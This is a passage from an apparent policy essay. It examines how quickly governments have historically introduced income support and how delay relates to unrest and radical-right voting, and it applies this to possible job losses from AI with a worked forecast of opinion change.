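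After the law passed, post offices began handing out applications for Social Security numbers in November 1936, according to *Social Security 1935-1941*. Workers and employers each began paying a tax of 1% of wages in January 1937, and the Supreme Court ruled the scheme constitutional that May. The old-age scheme paid only lump sums until 1940, when monthly pensions began. The original law had set these to start in 1942, but Congress moved the date forward when it amended the law in 1939.

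In a history of the programme written for the Social Security Administration, Martin calls the Depression a catalyst for the Act, but notes that old-age insurance was not designed to address the crisis. The means-tested parts of the law were meant to bring immediate relief. The government had been paying emergency relief since 1933, so the 1940 date makes it look slower than it was.

Unemployment insurance addressed job loss more directly, but it was still slow. Washington State passed its law in 1935, began taxing employers in 1938 and first paid benefits in 1939, according to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *Unemployment-insurance program turns 75*. By the end of October 1938, about 3.5 million workers had received benefits in 29 states and territories, according to *1938 social security* (2013), a blog post with official figures from the time. The average cheque for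 someone wholly out of work was $11.31, little more than a third of the $30 a week that California's "Ham and Eggs" campaign promised.

One reason for the delay is that an insurance fund needs money before it can pay anyone. From 1937 the federal unemployment tax was 2% of payroll for employers with eight or more workers. If every employer had paid it, 14 in every 100 workers were unemployed, and each drew half the average wage, the tax would raise 1.72 times the average annual wage per 100 workers each year (86 × 0.02). Benefits would cost 7 times the average annual wage (14 × 0.5), so a year of tax would pay for about three months of benefits.

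A government can avoid this wait by borrowing or by using general taxes. Borrowing may also be easier politically, because new contributions can be unpopular in a slump, as Swiss voters showed in 1931 when they rejected an old-age insurance law. But voters may then worry about the deficit, as many Americans did after 2008.

### Why existing schemes can grow faster

Congress passed its main pandemic relief law on 27 March 2020, about two weeks after businesses began to close. The IRS already had many people's bank details and sent the first one-off payments in mid-April. Congress also added $600 a week to the unemployment benefits that state agencies were already paying. *Wisconsin Invented Unemployment Insurance* (Walters, 2020) describes the system as a lifeline for 22 million Americans out of work that year.

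An agency can raise an existing benefit mostly by changing the amount, because it already has records of who is claiming and what they used to earn. A separate pandemic benefit for the self-employed took longer to arrive in many states because agencies had no wage records for them and had to find another way to check claims.

Emergency benefits also came faster than insurance in the past. Obinger and Schmitt's list of adoption dates includes seven countries that introduced unemployment assistance before insurance. Insurance followed one year later in Italy, two in Austria and Japan, three in Czechoslovakia, six in Poland, seven in Switzerland and nine in Germany. Assistance usually depends on need, so claimants don't have to build up contributions first.

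During the First World War, Britain extended its existing unemployment insurance to another 1.4 million workers, mainly in munitions, and by 1920 the scheme covered more than 11 million people. The government paid returning soldiers a temporary benefit more generous than the ordinary one, which added to the pressure to reform the scheme.

Governments that already have an unemployment benefit scheme don't always expand it when unemployment rises. In 1931, as the number of claimants rose, Britain cut unemployment benefits by 10%, raised contributions and introduced a means test for people who had used up their insurance benefits. Germany and Austria also cut benefits in the Depression. An existing scheme becomes more expensive as soon as unemployment rises, which gives opponents of public spending a reason to call for cuts.

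If the American government wanted to help accountants laid off because of AI, it could lengthen their unemployment benefits within weeks. Graduates who have never had a job would be harder to reach, because they have no earnings record on which to base a claim. Freelancers would also be harder to reach, and both groups would need a new scheme or at least new rules.

### What predicted early adoption

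Cutler and Johnson studied when 20 countries, most of them in Europe, introduced old-age and health insurance, to find out why some acted earlier than others. They read histories of each scheme and then fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without a scheme will adopt one in the next period.

If the chance of adoption is the same every year, the average wait is 1 divided by that chance. Counting from 1880, the countries waited about 42 years on average. A factor that made adoption 31% less likely each year would lengthen the average wait by about 19 years, to about 61 years (42 ÷ 0.69).

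That was the estimated delay for a country one standard deviation more ethnically and linguistically divided than average. Countries one standard deviation richer adopted social insurance about 12 years later. Countries that had always been democracies adopted it about 16 years later than those that had never been. But these estimates came from comparing a few factors at a time. When Cutler and Johnson put all the factors in one model, they could not rule out chance for any of them. They concluded that governments introduced social insurance for many different reasons.

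Recessions made little difference in Cutler and Johnson's study, which seems to contradict the American experience. They measured recessions by counting the years in the previous decade when the economy shrank, so a short, severe slump could count for less than a long, mild one. They also studied pensions and health care, which people need in good times too.

Unemployment insurance followed crises much more closely. Obinger and Schmitt list only four countries that introduced it before the First World War: France, Norway, Denmark and Britain. Another thirteen introduced it during the war or in its aftermath, including Soviet Russia, where the scheme existed mostly on paper. Five more did so during the Depression and four around the Second World War.

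The five countries that passed their first unemployment insurance laws during the Depression were Sweden in 1934, the United States and Yugoslavia in 1935, South Africa in 1937 and New Zealand in 1938. They took five to nine years from 1929, with a median of six. This is the best available estimate of how long a democracy in a slump needs to pass such a law, but it rests on only five countries, not all of them fully democratic. It also leaves out countries that had a slump and passed nothing, so the typical wait was longer.

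### Who or what pushed governments to act

Cutler and Johnson found weak evidence that countries where more people could vote acted later, the opposite of what we would expect if voters were the main cause. But a crisis can create a majority for insurance where there was none before. Obinger and Schmitt explain this with the political scientist Philipp Rehm's theory that voters become more willing to share a risk when it threatens more of them.

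Suppose 20 workers in 100 have a 20% chance of losing their job and the other 80 have a 1% chance. An insurance scheme charges everyone the same premium and pays the same benefit to anyone who loses their job. To cover its costs, the scheme must charge each worker 4.8% of the benefit, which is the average risk. Only the 20 high-risk workers can expect to get back more than they pay. If AI then raises the risk for 40 of the secure workers to 20%, the premium rises to 12.4%, but 60 workers now expect to gain. A majority would then want the scheme even if they cared only about money and did not mind risk.

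Voters can speed up a law even if it isn't the one they asked for. In the 1930s, American states where many people had a high risk of unemployment passed unemployment insurance earlier. Popular movements also helped the federal law pass. The Townsend plan would have cost about a third of national income, and Mitchell argues in *Old People Still Want Their ‘Ham and Eggs’* that such a radical proposal gave Roosevelt an opening for his more modest one.

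Bismarck wanted to stop the socialist movement, and wrote in 1871 that the way to do so was to carry out those of its demands that seemed justified. His government banned socialist organisations in 1878 and then passed the insurance laws. Workers with a claim on a state pension would have a reason to want the state to survive. Cutler and Johnson estimate that non-democracies introduced contributory pensions about 12 years earlier than democracies and means-tested pensions about 17 years later. This is consistent with Bismarck's motive, because means-tested pensions help the poorest, while contributory pensions also give better-paid industrial workers a reason to support the state.

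*Problem Pressure*, a study of the German laws, puts more weight on need, arguing that Germany acted first partly because its social problems were exceptionally severe. This is compatible with Bismarck's political motive, since the same problems made socialism a threat to him.

Organised workers influenced unemployment insurance in particular. Obinger and Schmitt's review of earlier research names the labour movement and liberal parties as important supporters. Employers feared that benefits would let workers hold out for higher wages and would fill unions' strike funds. Farmers did not want to pay for what they saw as an urban problem. AI could weaken the pressure from organised workers, because many of the professionals exposed to it have never belonged to a union. However, Golin and Rauh found that bad news about automation made people more interested in joining one.

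A willing government also needs officials who can run the scheme. Germany required employers to keep records of each worker's contributions, which few other states could have managed at the time. Britain opened public employment exchanges in 1909, two years before it introduced unemployment insurance, and used them to check whether claimants could find work. Every country that adopted unemployment insurance before 1950 set up employment exchanges first or at about the same time.

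Robertson argues in *Bias of American Federalism* that the design of state governments in the United States meant reformers needed unusually large majorities. By 1934, 28 states had passed old-age pension laws but only one had passed unemployment insurance. Yet Americans did not oppose all public pensions. Orloff and Skocpol's *Why Not Equal Protection?* compares Britain, which had four modern social programmes before the First World War, with the United States, which had greatly expanded pensions for Civil War veterans.

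Governments also copied each other. Lloyd George visited Germany in 1908 and came back convinced that its insurance worked. France recovered Alsace and Lorraine from Germany in 1919, found that people there liked their German insurance, and later extended compulsory insurance to the whole country. German occupiers imposed health insurance in the Netherlands in 1941.

The evidence that countries copy each other's programmes is stronger in global data than among rich countries. Cutler and Johnson found no sign that countries adopted programmes sooner after another country with the same language had adopted them. But *The Global Emergence of Social Protection* (Obinger, Schmitt and colleagues, 2015), which covered 177 territories from 1820 to 2013, found that adoption by neighbours mattered in every region and period, as did membership of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which advises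 governments on labour and social policy. Obinger and Schmitt also found that war, the ILO and the example of nearby countries influenced the adoption of unemployment insurance in the Global South since 1950 more than domestic conditions did.

If one large country introduced a benefit for workers displaced by AI and it seemed to work, most other countries could copy the design and provide support sooner. This would not shorten the wait in the first country, and the countries with the most advanced AI companies may be the most reluctant to go first, for fear of discouraging those companies.

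### Why enacted policies tend to stay

Once a policy has passed, it often outlasts the circumstances that produced it. Close referendums are a good way to measure this, because a proposal that gets 51% of the vote is probably much like one that gets 49%. One dataset covers more than 800 American state policies since 1900 whose results came within 2.5 points of the threshold for passing. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed.

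Many of the policies that failed their first vote passed within a few years or decades, as Swiss maternity insurance did. After that, the gap between the two groups closed very slowly. The best explanation is that people stop paying attention. Voters showed little sign of coming to like a policy because it was in force, so many policies probably survive because nobody is trying to repeal them.

Benefit levels may be less durable than the schemes that pay them. When Congress rejects a bill, it often passes a weaker version later, and the same seems to happen with taxes, where legislators can agree on a number between two positions. Legislators could likewise cut a $1,000 payment to $500 without ending the scheme. Alaska first paid its dividend in 1982 and was still paying it more than forty years later, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half.

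Social insurance is particularly durable. Cutler and Johnson found that countries often added earnings-related pensions to a basic scheme but did not later return to the basic scheme alone. In their account, opposition to pension reforms brought down a French government in 1995 and an Italian one in 1998. Pensioners notice a cut immediately, so a pension never fades from public attention as a minor regulation might.

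Emergency payments don't have this protection if the law includes an end date. The extra $600 a week in American unemployment benefits expired at the end of July 2020, four months after Congress approved it, and supporters needed to win another vote to keep it. The payment might have lasted much longer if it had continued until Congress voted to end it. The end date could matter as much as the amount for people displaced by AI, who may need support for years.

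### What legislators propose for AI

So far, legislators have said very little about supporting people who lose their jobs to AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keywords to find 19,411 speeches that might be about AI, then used a language model to identify 5,317 about AI and work and to record what each speaker wanted to do about it.

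| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investing in AI and helping organisations adopt it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Compensation came up 125 times. About 80 of these mentions (64%) were about income support and safety nets, and the rest were about shorter working hours. Income support was therefore mentioned about once for every 19,000 speeches in the whole collection.

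When legislators described AI as a threat to work, more than half of what they said was about displacement and lost income. They mostly responded with regulation, which partly matches what Americans want, but few are proposing the bigger unemployment benefits that most American voters would also support if AI companies paid for them.

The model may have missed some mentions of compensation, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Even if it had found only half of them, the true share would still be below 5%. How the speeches were selected is a bigger limitation. The count would miss a member of parliament who called for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI or automation, although her proposal would help displaced workers just as much.

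Chueri and Törnberg found little support for compensation, almost all of it on the left. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to promote its adoption. The parties best placed to pass a compensation law are therefore among the least likely to be preparing one. Radical-right parties, which attract many workers exposed to automation, talked about AI much as mainstream conservatives did.

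Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to almost 0.6% in early 2026. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that visible job losses might bring compensation back into politics.

Senator Bernie Sanders warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. The bill might slow job losses, but it would not pay anyone who had already lost a job. Sanders has also proposed a public fund that would hold half of AI companies' stock. The fund could eventually produce income to distribute, but only after it had acquired the stock.

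Governments can respond quickly to job losses even with little debate beforehand. Hardly any legislators were discussing emergency payments for a pandemic in 2019, but Congress passed them within weeks of the first closures. The pandemic, however, put millions of people out of work at once. If AI reduces hiring over several years, there may be no single moment when legislators feel they have to act.

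The length of the wait would depend heavily on the kind of support. If large AI layoffs began in January 2027, payments from a new contributory scheme would start in spring 2037 on the timetable of America's first monthly pensions, or in late 2033 on Wisconsin's timetable. Modern agencies could set up a scheme faster than officials with paper files, but computers would shorten only the time between passing the law and making the first payments.

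Legislators could shorten the wait for income support by passing the necessary laws before job losses occur. American law already lengthens unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is very high, and Congress could make those extensions longer or start them sooner. It could also define how graduates and freelancers would qualify. An automatic extension would start as soon as unemployment reached the set level, even if most voters had not yet changed their minds about redistribution.

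## What happens when income support comes late

Machines that replaced workers have helped cause riots, and spending cuts in the Depression helped the Nazis win votes. It is less clear that income support prevents such damage, because many voters who turn to the radical right have jobs but fear losing status. Workers could also find income support harder to win if it is delayed until employers no longer need them.

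### What counts as instability

The eighth premise is that income support arrives before serious instability. Researchers can observe instability in three forms: unrest, such as riots, general strikes and political violence; votes for anti-system parties, which campaign against the established parties and sometimes against democracy itself; and democratic breakdown, when a government stops holding free elections.

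These outcomes differ greatly in seriousness. Some counts of unrest include peaceful demonstrations, which are a normal part of democracy. Many radical-right parties accept election results, so a rise in their vote is much weaker evidence of danger than a coup, although the Nazis also gained their first millions of votes in free elections.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The clearest evidence that automation can cause unrest comes from the "Captain Swing" riots in the English countryside. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began attacking the machines. The riots spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities.

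In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes to find out whether the machines had caused the riots. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the machines' effect on unrest look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines paid off only for wheat, which English farmers tended to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with only heavy clay soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay, and they had fewer riots. Before the machines spread, soil had made no clear difference to unrest.

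By this method, each recorded machine led to more than six extra riots, versus about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Most machines were never advertised, so each recorded one probably stands for several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement for one.

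The machines caused less unrest where workers could find other jobs. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI may be more like a labourer far from a town if the other office jobs she could do are disappearing too.

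Machines began spreading faster around 1810, but the riots came about twenty years later, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. A long calm after the first job losses is therefore weak evidence that people have accepted them.

In an American Economic Association article about the study, Voth concludes that unrest becomes much more likely, perhaps inevitable, if governments don't support workers displaced by technology. His data don't establish this, because England already had poor relief in 1830, though it was under strain, and the study did not test whether parishes with more generous relief had fewer riots.

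### When governments cut spending

A government can also provoke unrest by taking support away. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth used New York Times reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when public spending was rising, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it cut 5% or more.

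Recessions alone don't explain the unrest. Ponticelli and Voth estimate that a country of 10 million people whose economy shrinks by 2% can expect about 0.1 incidents of unrest in a year if it cuts spending by 1% of GDP, and about 0.7 if it cuts spending by 10% of GDP. If its economy shrinks by 10% and it cuts spending by 1% of GDP, it can expect about 0.3. Tax rises made no clear difference.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For a cut of 2.5% of GDP, the basic comparison gives 0.16 extra incidents per 10 million people. An estimate based only on cuts that followed similar cuts in neighbouring countries is ten times larger. Governments may avoid cuts when they expect protests, which would make the basic comparison understate the effect. But neighbours' budgets predict a country's own budget only moderately well, so the larger estimate could be too high.

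Most of the extra incidents were demonstrations, riots and general strikes rather than coups or assassinations. The link appeared only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies suppress protest. It was also stronger in countries with more telephones per person, where people could organise more easily.

For AI, the result matters most if a government introduces temporary support and then lets it expire. Paying $20,000 a year to a tenth of American workers would cost about 1% of US output, and in Ponticelli and Voth's data, cuts of that size did not come with extra unrest. But those cuts were usually spread over many programmes. If this payment ended, 16 million people would lose most of their income on the same day. Protests could start before then, as they did in France in 1995, when they broke out as soon as the prime minister presented his cuts to parliament.

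### Austerity and the Nazi vote

Germany in the early 1930s is the main example of mass unemployment followed by the end of a democracy. Unemployment rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded with emergency decrees that cut spending and raised taxes. In 1931 his government sharply reduced how long people could claim unemployment relief and excluded almost everyone under 21 from welfare benefits, though it partly reversed this later in the year.

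*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) finds that the Nazis gained more where austerity was harsher. It compares spending in 98 cities and income taxes in 1,024 districts with the results of the four national elections from 1930 to 1933. The national government imposed much of the austerity, so its severity in each place depended on how that place had previously raised and spent money. Neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different state budgets, showed the same pattern.

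*Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*, a summary by Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2020) of their own research, reports that austerity one standard deviation harsher raised the Nazi vote by 2 to 5 percentage points. If that held nationwide, easing austerity by the same amount everywhere would have cut the Nazi share in July 1932 from 37% to between 32% and 35%, and the Nazis would still have been the largest party. But comparing places can't establish the national effect, because Brüning's austerity decrees may also have discredited the government in places they barely affected.

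Cuts to health and housing mattered most for the Nazi vote. In cities that cut health spending further, deaths rose more and the Nazis did better. Taxes mattered too, though they did not in Ponticelli and Voth's study of unrest. Brüning had raised income tax rates proportionally most for people on low incomes, who may have voted against the government without ever joining a riot.

The unemployed were more likely to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis appealed more to people just above them, such as the self-employed and residents of small towns, who still had something to lose. A government that protected only the unemployed would not have helped many of the voters who brought Hitler to power.

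The Nazi Party's share of the German vote rose from just over 2% in May 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, or about 8 percentage points per year. Support for redistribution usually grows much more slowly. A typical steady trend in American opinion is 1.1 points per year.

Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, began to ease austerity in the second half of 1932, with job programmes and public works. The Nazi vote fell to 33.1% that November. The economy was also starting to recover and Germany's creditors had in effect cancelled its war debts, so the new programmes may explain little of the fall. Hitler still became chancellor in January 1933.

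German democracy broke down about five years after the country's economy peaked. Democracies that passed their first unemployment insurance laws during the Depression took a median of six years to do so. But Germany had had unemployment insurance since 1927, so having a law in time was not enough to save its democracy. The United States also had extremely high unemployment and remained a democracy, so job losses alone don't explain the breakdown either.

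### Robots and the radical right

Recent automation has had milder political effects. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They could not measure each person's exposure to robots from their current job alone, because automation may already have changed that job. A man who would once have worked in a car factory might now deliver parcels, and a score based on that job would make him look unaffected by robots.

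The researchers instead estimated which jobs a person with his education, age and other characteristics would probably have held in his region before robots spread. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast his country was installing robots.

According to Bocconi University's account of the study, a voter more exposed to automation than three-quarters of people was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a voter less exposed than three-quarters. That gap is large given that these parties averaged only about 5% of the vote in the sample. Exposed voters were also less satisfied with democracy.

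Dolan (2022) reports in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that the radical left also gained, but less than the radical right. Stanig told Dolan that automation is one of many causes of the radical right's success.

AI may not have the same effect yet, because many exposed workers still expect to gain from it and lean away from the populist right. The robot results are a better guide to what could happen if those workers started losing good jobs and had to take worse ones.

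### Does compensation prevent the damage?

In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, Jane Gingrich (2019) found that compensation did little to stop people exposed to automation from moving to the populist right. If these voters had moved because they lost income, more generous benefits should have held them back.

American evidence from the 1930s is more encouraging. In *New Deal, New Patriots*, Caprettini and Voth found that people who benefited from New Deal spending were more patriotic during the Second World War. They bought more war bonds, volunteered more often and won more medals as soldiers. Volunteering in the First World War had not been higher in the places that later received more New Deal money, so the money had not just gone to places that were already patriotic. Some areas received more farm support because of droughts or because their representatives sat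 on the right committees in Congress, and these areas showed the same rise in patriotism.

The two findings suggest different answers to whether government help makes people more loyal to the political system, although they don't directly contradict each other, since a person can buy war bonds and still vote for a populist. Several differences between the two cases could explain the different answers.

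The New Deal and Western European unemployment benefits differed in how large and how new the help was. The New Deal expanded the federal government's role more than anything before it, at a time when many families had no other income. Western European countries already had unemployment benefits when companies began using robots. A worker who receives a benefit she always expected may feel no particular gratitude, even if she would be furious to lose it.

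Timing explains less than one might expect, because late income support can still repair some of the damage if democracy survives until then. The New Deal began in 1933, almost four years after the 1929 crash, and still seems to have won people's loyalty.

Loss of status is probably a more important difference. Thomas Kurer followed routine workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland over time. *The declining middle*, a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body, reports his view that these workers vote for the populist right to protect their social standing, not because they are already in hardship. According to another IFOW summary, the radical right gains from people who fear moving down, while those already in hardship tend to become apathetic.

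*Polarizing Automation* (2021), a master's-level thesis using surveys from 19 countries, found that people more exposed to automation wanted more redistribution and also held more authoritarian attitudes. Only the authoritarian attitudes predicted a vote for the populist right. If that finding holds, a government could give exposed workers the redistribution they want without changing how they vote.

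Unemployment benefits also don't reach most of the people who fear losing their jobs. Suppose automation threatens 100 workers, 10 of them lose their jobs, and all 100 become 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. Even if benefits eliminated this increase among the 10 who receive them, the average effect would fall only from 3.5 points to about 3.2. Benefits would have a larger effect if the other 90 felt safer knowing they could claim them. But those workers would have to trust the scheme, and a guaranteed income wouldn't ensure that they could find another job of the same standing.

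The form of payment may matter for the same reason. The New Deal gave many of the unemployed wages for public work and paid farmers who kept farming, so they could see themselves as contributing. A former machine operator who receives a cheque might be able to pay his rent but still feel that nobody needs his skills. This fits the American preference for jobs over cash, but neither study compares different kinds of help, so the idea remains a guess.

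The evidence that cutting support does harm is stronger than the evidence that adding it helps. Prompt income support would prevent hardship, which is reason enough to provide it, and would probably reduce the risk of unrest. It should not be expected to stop the radical right from growing.

### Could delay close the window?

When support comes late, people suffer longer, and politics may become more extreme in the meantime. A more pessimistic view is that if support is delayed too long, it may never come.

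The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to avoid revolution. When workers threatened to revolt, the elite could promise to share its wealth, but workers knew it could break that promise once the threat passed. Giving workers the vote made the promise believable because they could use their votes to demand redistribution later.

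The Swing riots partly fit this account. Caprettini and Voth note that the riots led to institutional reform, citing research on the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. But most workers still couldn't vote, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher. Unrest can force a concession that mainly benefits people other than the rioters.

Strikes put pressure on employers because production stops without workers. AI could weaken that pressure. Suppose a general strike lasts four weeks and stops only the work that people do.

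| Share of work done by people | Output lost in a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

If income support costs 1% of output, then in the first two cases business owners would lose less by agreeing to it than by enduring the strike. In the third case they would not, and by then far more people would need the support.

The table assumes that AI could carry on without the people on strike. If the last 10% of the work included maintaining power stations, a strike could stop everything, and those few workers would be very powerful. People who had already lost their jobs, such as a displaced accountant, can't strike and depend on others to do it for them, but the workers who can strike might use their power to get higher pay for themselves instead.

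Automation has already weakened organised labour somewhat. In a study of 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell more in regions more exposed to industrial robots, because jobs moved to industries with fewer union members. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions is one reason why workers hurt by automation have turned to the right.

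In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to AI that can do almost everything people do. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments that rely less on people will tend to outcompete those that rely on them more. This could happen without any AI rebelling, and elections may continue while voters lose influence over what the state does.

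If people lose influence in one area, they could also lose it faster in another. For example, a company that no longer pays many workers could spend more on lobbying for weaker regulation, which would let it automate further. A government that can police its streets with machines has less reason to worry that its officers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and health care, because its income doesn't depend on its citizens' productivity. Economists call the poor results of many such countries the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to lose their incentive to invest in people in the same way if most income comes from AI. They want AI tools to spread widely, so that ordinary people stay economically useful, and democratic institutions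 to become stronger before that incentive disappears.

In both works, the danger of delay depends on how fast AI improves. If a law takes six years to pass, the unions supporting it could be strong when the campaign begins but weak by the time of the vote.

### Replies to the argument

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory lends this point some support, since it holds that the purpose of extending the vote was to make redistribution last after the threat of revolt had passed. Sixteen million unemployed Americans would be a large group of voters, and their families would add millions more.

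But people have to vote, and Golin and Rauh's experiment suggests that workers who fear automation are less likely to. A well-funded campaign can also influence the result, as may have happened in California's vote on the billionaire tax. Kulveit and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect their votes. Displacing a tenth of workers wouldn't create that problem, because the economy would still depend on the rest.

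People who don't work can also win transfers. Pensioners can't strike, but in 2024 Swiss voters gave them a 13th monthly pension payment each year. Some governments also keep supporting their citizens after finding oil. Alaska still pays its oil dividend, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has kept a generous welfare state.

But pensioners are a stronger voting bloc than displaced workers would be, and governments, including Bismarck's, created many pension schemes when they feared organised workers. Pensions are therefore better evidence that people without bargaining power can keep a transfer than that they could win a new one.

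Compensation should also become easier to afford as AI raises output. In Bocconi University's account, Colantone argues that firms that adopt robots succeed and produce wealth that governments could tax to help the losers, whereas competition from Chinese imports ruined whole industrial districts. If AI raised output by 15%, as Goldman estimates, the gain would be about fifteen times the cost of paying a tenth of American workers $20,000 a year. Paying half of all workers that amount would cost about 5% of today's output, a third of the gain.

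Owners of AI companies might accept such a tax to avoid even a small risk of unrest. This weakens the pessimistic argument considerably, because people with little bargaining power can still win something that costs others little. But the problem remains, since oil-rich governments have often chosen not to help their citizens when they could. A payment that kept people out of poverty could also be tiny compared with what the owners gained.

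The replies are strongest for the next few years, when most people will still have jobs and votes and the cost would be modest, and weaker if AI does nearly all the work before any income support scheme for displaced workers exists. Pensions have lasted partly because workers won them early and then had decades to defend them. A scheme for displaced workers could have the same protection if it passed while most of its future claimants were still employed.

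## A worked forecast for large job losses from AI

If AI displaced a tenth of American workers within three years, nationwide support for income assistance would probably rise by about 2 percentage points, though it could also fall. Congress could still lengthen unemployment benefits, because most voters already favour that. A permanent basic income would need a much larger shift in opinion, and its chance of becoming law within five years is a few per cent.

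### Four sources of change

The change in national support, in percentage points, is the sum of four terms:

change = (D × J) + (E × G) + N − T

D is the share of adults who lose their jobs, and J is the support that losing a job adds. E is the share who keep their jobs but start to see them as exposed, and G is the support that exposure adds. N is how much support changes among everyone else in response to bad national news. J and G count only how much further displaced and exposed workers move, so N applies to all adults. T is the support that disappears once the government has given some help.

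If 10% of workers lost their jobs, about 6% of adults would be affected. Even if each job loss made a person 20 percentage points more likely to favour income support, national support would rise by only 1.2 points. An effect of 10 points is a safer central value, because studies that followed people through job loss found effects ranging from large in the United States to none in Germany.

Suppose support for redistribution rose by as much as 20 percentage points among displaced workers. Half of all adults, or about five in six workers, would still have to lose their jobs for this effect alone to raise national support by 10 points.

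The second term depends on workers who feel safe now. About half of American workers put their chance of losing their job to AI below 5%, so at most about 30% of adults could start to feel exposed. European clerks were 7 points more likely than similar managers to favour redistribution, and Golin and Rauh's experiment implies a rise of about 3 points among workers whose fear grows by 30 points. The central value is 5 points, between these two estimates. The low value is 0 because professionals exposed to AI have so far favoured redistribution less than other workers.

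Values for N vary widely across past crises. American support for helping the needy fell by 6 points between 2007 and 2009, while the share of British adults who thought benefits were too high fell by 2.8 points in the first wave of the pandemic. For the high value, this forecast uses 2.5 points per year, which is about as fast as American opinion usually moves in a steady trend and would add 7.5 points in three years. The central value is 2.

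T could be zero, since Brooks and Manza found evidence against a thermostatic response after 2008. But British attitudes to benefits changed by about 3 points per year while the government was cutting benefits. If opinion responded as strongly to new benefits, and the government introduced them after one year, support could fall by 6 points over the next two years. The central value of T is 2, because the cuts probably explain only part of the British change.

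| Term, for a tenth of jobs lost in three years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly displaced: 6% of adults × 0, 10 or 20 points | 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Newly exposed: 30% of adults × 0, 5 or 7 points | 0 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Response to national news | −6 | +2 | +7.5 |
| Response to help already given | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −12 | +2.1 | +10.8 |

The four terms are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are unrelated, the total will probably fall between about −7 and +8. The lowest total may also include one drop twice, because some of the fall in American support after 2007 could have been a response to new government programmes.

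### The input that matters most

The forecast depends most on N, the response of everyone else. Moving N from its low to its high value changes the total by 13.5 points, compared with 6 points for T, 2.1 for exposure and 1.2 for job loss. If AI displaced a fifth of workers instead of a tenth, and nothing else changed, the central estimate would rise by only 0.6 points.

A large shift therefore has to come from people who still have jobs, and party leaders could cause one without any further layoffs. Suppose 30% of adults support a party whose leaders endorse a new benefit, and a fifth of those supporters switch to favouring it as a result. National support rises by 6 points, five times the largest increase from displaced workers in the table. If the leaders oppose the benefit instead and as many supporters follow them, national support falls by 6 points.

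Nobody knows which way N would go in an AI shock. The best early evidence would be a poll that asked employed people the same question before and after a wave of layoffs. It would need about 4,000 respondents each time, because two polls of 1,000 can differ by 4 points by chance.

### A check against real votes

In Hamburg, 37.3% of voters backed a basic income pilot in 2025. A similar proposal would need another 12.7 points to reach half. That would take about six years if support grew by 2 points per year, the average gain for Swiss maternity insurance, or a little over five years at 2.4 points per year, the rate for the Swiss pension increase.

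Both speeds are probably too high for a prediction based on job losses, because Swiss campaigners redesigned their proposals and inflation raised support for the pension increase. At the central estimate of 2.1 points in three years, or 0.7 per year, the Hamburg proposal would need 18 years to reach a majority. To reach one within three years, it would have to gain 4.2 points per year. Support for maternity insurance grew that fast between 1984 and 1987, when parliament offered a much cheaper version, but the proposal still lost.

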